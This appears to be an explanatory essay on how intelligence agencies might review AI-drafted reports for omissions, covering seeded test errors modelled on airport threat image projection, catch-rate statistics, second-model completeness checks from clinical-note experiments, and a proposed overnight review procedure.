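Giving the reviewers different jobs is meant to keep them from missing the same problems. One checks the draft against the reports it cites. The other reads the source file before seeing the draft, writes down what any item on the strike should say, and then compares those notes with the draft. That way, someone still forms a conclusion from the reporting, as the analyst did when she wrote the item herself.

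The argument for using two reviewers is good, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. Using two also takes a second person's time, and each reviewer may assume that the other has dealt with a doubtful sentence. One of them has to be responsible for the final wording.

### Minimum times, labels and triage by hand

A minimum review time addresses haste and is easy to enforce, because the system can block approval for the first 30 minutes. But the evidence for it is poor. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Chen and Howe explain that a delay can prevent mistakes caused by responding too fast in an easy search, but doesn't reduce misses in a difficult one.

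A reviewer can also meet the 30-minute requirement by leaving the draft open without reading it. Requiring her to open ten uncited reports would at least focus the time on omissions. Either rule takes up editors' time, since spending 30 minutes on each of 72 drafts takes 36 of the six editors' combined 48 hours.

A label such as "A model selected the reports; the analyst opened 12 of 40" would be more useful than a mark showing only that AI wrote the report, because it shows readers what nobody has checked. A mark of AI authorship is very easy to add and might have prompted earlier questions about the report on the Chinese ship, but when researchers told people that AI had written a research abstract, it hardly changed how much they edited it.

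Analysts could counter skill loss by regularly triaging files without AI. If sorting one source file by hand every two weeks takes an analyst four hours longer than using the model, the extra time is 5 per cent of an 80-hour fortnight. The medical evidence on whether people lose such skills is inconsistent, and no one seems to have tested whether this much practice preserves them. The exercise would still be useful, because the agency could compare her selections with the model's to see which reports the model tends to leave out.

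### Fake bombs at the airport

An agency could test whether any of these changes works by planting errors for reviewers to find, like the four in the physicians' drafts. Airports have used a similar method for years. Their security screeners have much the same problem as intelligence reviewers, since few bags contain a weapon and a screener who misses one may never find out.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the added image learns at once that it was a test, and the system records the share of these images that each screener detects. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate need extra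 training and must pass a test before they return to work.

Screeners at the airport in the study detected an average of 88 per cent of the fake threats, but some were too easy to spot. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 test images and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, while others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 per cent of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of those with a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners would find real threats, but is still useful for comparing screeners.

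Seeded drafts could be too easy in the same way. When Fox and colleagues built a test set of clinical notes, they tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An agency could avoid some of this by withholding the intercept from the drafting model but leaving it in the reviewer's source file, so that the model writes an ordinary draft without it. Someone would still need to check that the same fact had not reached the model through another report.

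### Do the tests make people better at finding real flaws?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so seeding drafts with errors might help reviewers catch more real ones, as well as measure how well they review. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers scattered extra test images among the real ones, the students found 75.6 per cent of the real targets, up from 68.0 per cent.

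In an earlier experiment with 160 students, those whose test images all contained a T got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. An agency that seeds drafts only with false statements may therefore not help reviewers catch omissions. Seeded omissions may also need to vary, because reviewers who keep finding missing intercepts might start to look mainly for intercepts.

Chen and Howe compared this approach with double reading at the same workload. One person, rather than two, viewed each image and spent the time saved on test images that always contained a target. In the first experiment, which used letters, correct detections rose and false alarms probably did too. In the second, which used blurred discs that looked more like tumours, both clearly rose. People had become more willing to say "yes" but not convincingly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe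 did not recommend a clinical trial.

False alarms did not increase in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, possibly because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. A doubtful omission is harder to recognise, more like a blurred disc, so an editor who expects to find flaws may add an unnecessary caveat to a sound warning.

The number of fakes is also a problem. Roughly four in ten of the images in Chen and Howe's arrangement were tests. At that rate, an editor with 30 real drafts a week would also have to review about 21 fake ones. A few fake drafts a month could measure an office's catch rate, but might be too few to change how anyone reads.

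### Working out a catch rate

Suppose an agency seeds 50 omissions over six months and its reviewers catch 30, or 60 per cent. The sample is small, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. With a caught share *p* of 0.6, a sample *n* of 50 and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson interval (a standard method for small samples) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.638 ± 0.141)/1.077,

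or about 46 to 72 per cent. The agency could conclude that its reviewers miss at least a quarter of such omissions, but not whether they catch more than half. The real uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers handled most of the drafts.

Seeded omissions are far too imprecise a measure to rank individual editors after a few tests. If an editor catches six of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. To compare two ways of organising review, the agency would need about 150 seeded omissions under each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent.

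The agency also has to count how often reviewers object to sound drafts, since a reviewer who sends back everything will catch every seeded flaw. The 60 per cent catch rate would apply only to the kinds of omission in the test. If the seeded omissions were easier to spot than real ones, reviewers would catch a smaller share of the real ones.

### Keeping seeded flaws out of released products

When baggage screeners are tested with a fake gun, it disappears once they respond, and the passenger's bag is harmless. Seeding a flaw in an intelligence draft is riskier because the flaw stays there until someone removes it, and a reviewer who misses it will approve the draft with the flaw still in it. There seems to be no public procedure for handling this risk, but the main safeguards are fairly easy to work out.

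The safest method is to use old cases that nobody will publish again, though reviewers may recognise them as tests. To test live work, a small team outside the chain of review could keep the clean draft and give the reviewer a copy with a marking that the release system can detect but she can't see. As soon as she approved or rejected the copy, the team would tell her about the test and give her the clean draft. She would then transfer any other corrections she had made and complete the review.

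The release system should block any document with the marking. It should also compare outgoing products with the seeded passages, in case someone has copied the text into a new file. The seeded copy must stay out of shared databases, where another analyst or a model could find it and treat it as genuine. The team should end every test before the draft goes to other agencies.

An agency shouldn't plant test errors in a live warning of an attack, or in a live report that forces may act on within hours, because even a short delay could do harm. Old cases are better for testing the review of these products.

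### What can a second model add?

A model reads much faster than an editor, so an agency might ask a second model what the draft has missed. Fox and colleagues tested this with clinical notes in August 2026. They paired complete notes with versions that each contained one known flaw, and had a model judge each note against the transcript of the consultation. A score of 1 means the model always rated the flawed note below the complete one, and 0.5 means it did so no more often than chance.

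Across eight ways of asking, the model scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Changing the wording, taking several votes or having software improve the instructions helped little. When asked for a yes or no on completeness, the model marked as incomplete 40 to 42 per cent of notes with an omission, but also about 32 per cent of complete ones.

Review worked better when the model first listed the facts the transcript establishes, then checked whether each one was in the note, which gave it specific items to look for. Fox and colleagues tried this both as separate steps and as one long prompt to a model that had room to reason.

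| | Separate steps | One instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and how serious it is | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Omissions caught when the note repeats the fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |

Suppose the single instruction worked as well on an agency's drafts as it did on these notes, and 20 of every 100 drafts had an important omission. It would flag about 7 of those 20, along with 5 of the 80 sound drafts. Of the 88 drafts without a flag, nearly 13 would still have an omission. The chance of an omission would therefore fall only from 20 to about 14 per cent when a draft had no flag, which is too small a drop to justify skipping the source file. Reviewers might skip it anyway, since British breast-screening readers found fewer cancers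 when the AI had failed to flag them.

The way a check reports its result also affects how many omissions it catches. In one test, complete notes contained on average 95.3 per cent of the listed facts and notes with an omission 92.9 per cent, since one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. Showing an editor "93 per cent of key facts covered" would therefore be nearly useless. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging a note whenever any critical fact was missing found 2.7 times as many omissions as using the percentage.

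This method would probably be harder to apply to intelligence, because forty reports contain many more facts than one consultation and a briefing item should leave most of them out. When a crude version of the method checked about 62 facts per consultation without first removing the unimportant ones, it wrongly flagged 98.7 per cent of complete notes. An agency's model would have to judge which facts are relevant to the president's question, which is close to the judgement that originally went wrong. A different developer's model might make different mistakes, but it has to work from the whole source file, not just the fifteen reports that the first model chose.

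On real notes from commercial products, the two methods flagged more of the notes with known omissions (52 and 85 per cent), but they also flagged 22 and 44 per cent of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no errors. That audit was strict about what counted as an error, so some of these flags may have been correct. An agency would still need to reset the thresholds using its own drafts.

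The main tests used GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better. A second model family, Gemini, was better at flagging single notes but had the same weakness on omissions. The separate-steps method was also poor at detecting invented content, so an agency that used it would need another check for false statements.

### Pfaff's five recommendations

In June 2026, the CIA's journal published five recommendations for analysis with generative AI by Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University. She offers them for intelligence leaders to consider and doesn't test them. Researchers in other fields have tested some of them in experiments.

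| Recommendation | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Show which parts came from AI and describe the prompts | Partly. Labels hardly changed how people edited AI text. No known test of disclosing prompts |
| Require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques | No known test on AI drafts |
| Use several models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusion | Partly. Radiologists who saw the same AI's answers agreed more with one another, but that doesn't show that several models would help |
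| Train analysts in the limits of AI | Yes, with mixed results. Training on automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions but not to miss fewer events |
| Create audit logs, validation steps and reviews after mistakes | Partly. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. No known test of logs or later reviews |

Becker and colleagues mention that recording people on video during a search improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Similarly, an analyst who knows that the system logs what she opens may take more care without getting much better at spotting an unusual omission.

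Devil's advocacy could also help with the strike item. A colleague who is told to argue that the strike will end this week has a reason to look for reports of a settlement. But none of the five recommendations specifically tells a reviewer to search the reporting that the draft leaves out.

### A procedure for one overnight item

Suppose a model has drafted the strike item by 6 p.m., citing 15 of the 40 reports, and the analyst hasn't seen the draft. Editing closes at midnight. The procedure below combines the more promising steps.

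| Time | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00–6.10 p.m. | With the draft closed, the analyst writes an estimate and up to five questions whose answers would change it | Mixed experiments on judging first; reasoning for the questions |
| 6.10–8.10 | She reads all forty reports and lists the facts that the item must reflect | Reasoning |
| 6.10–7.10 | The editor reads the draft and opens the 15 cited reports through its links | Reasoning |
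| 6.10–6.30 | A second model lists the important facts in the file and checks the draft for each | Experiments on clinical notes |
| 8.10–8.40 | The analyst opens the draft, marks each fact on her list as present or absent, and only then sees the model's flags | Reasoning, by analogy with the clinical models |
| 8.40–9.00 | She and the editor correct the draft. If it was a test, they move their corrections to the clean version | Airport practice for the test; reasoning for the switch |
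| 9.00–11.00 | Other offices comment, including the NSA staff who handled the intercepts | Reasoning and existing practice |
| 11.00–11.30 | The editor makes final changes and adds a note saying what the model did and which reports people opened | Weak evidence on labels; reasoning for the details |
| Until 6.00 a.m. | The overnight staff check new reporting against the analyst's questions, and phone her if something answers one | Reasoning |

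This takes nearly five hours of the analyst's and editor's time, so an agency couldn't do it for every item. It makes most sense when someone may act on the report. Reading a whole file of 200 reports would take ten hours, so the analyst would have to start with her questions, the model's flags and the list of uncited reports, and add a random sample of the rest.

For the strike item, the analyst is certain to open the intercept, but she may not see its importance. If she recognises it half the time, as clinicians with the source did with omissions, and the model independently flags it 25 to 37 per cent of the time, at least one of them will catch it 63 to 69 per cent of the time. Both rates come from medicine. The true chance could be lower if the analyst and the model tend to miss the same reports, or higher because she has already written down the question that the intercept answers.

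The second model's check is the only step with a measured gain in finding omissions, and the gain is modest. Reading the whole file before the draft probably helps more, but this is supported mainly by reasoning. An agency could test it by deliberately leaving the same material out of two sets of drafts and having analysts read the file first for only one set.
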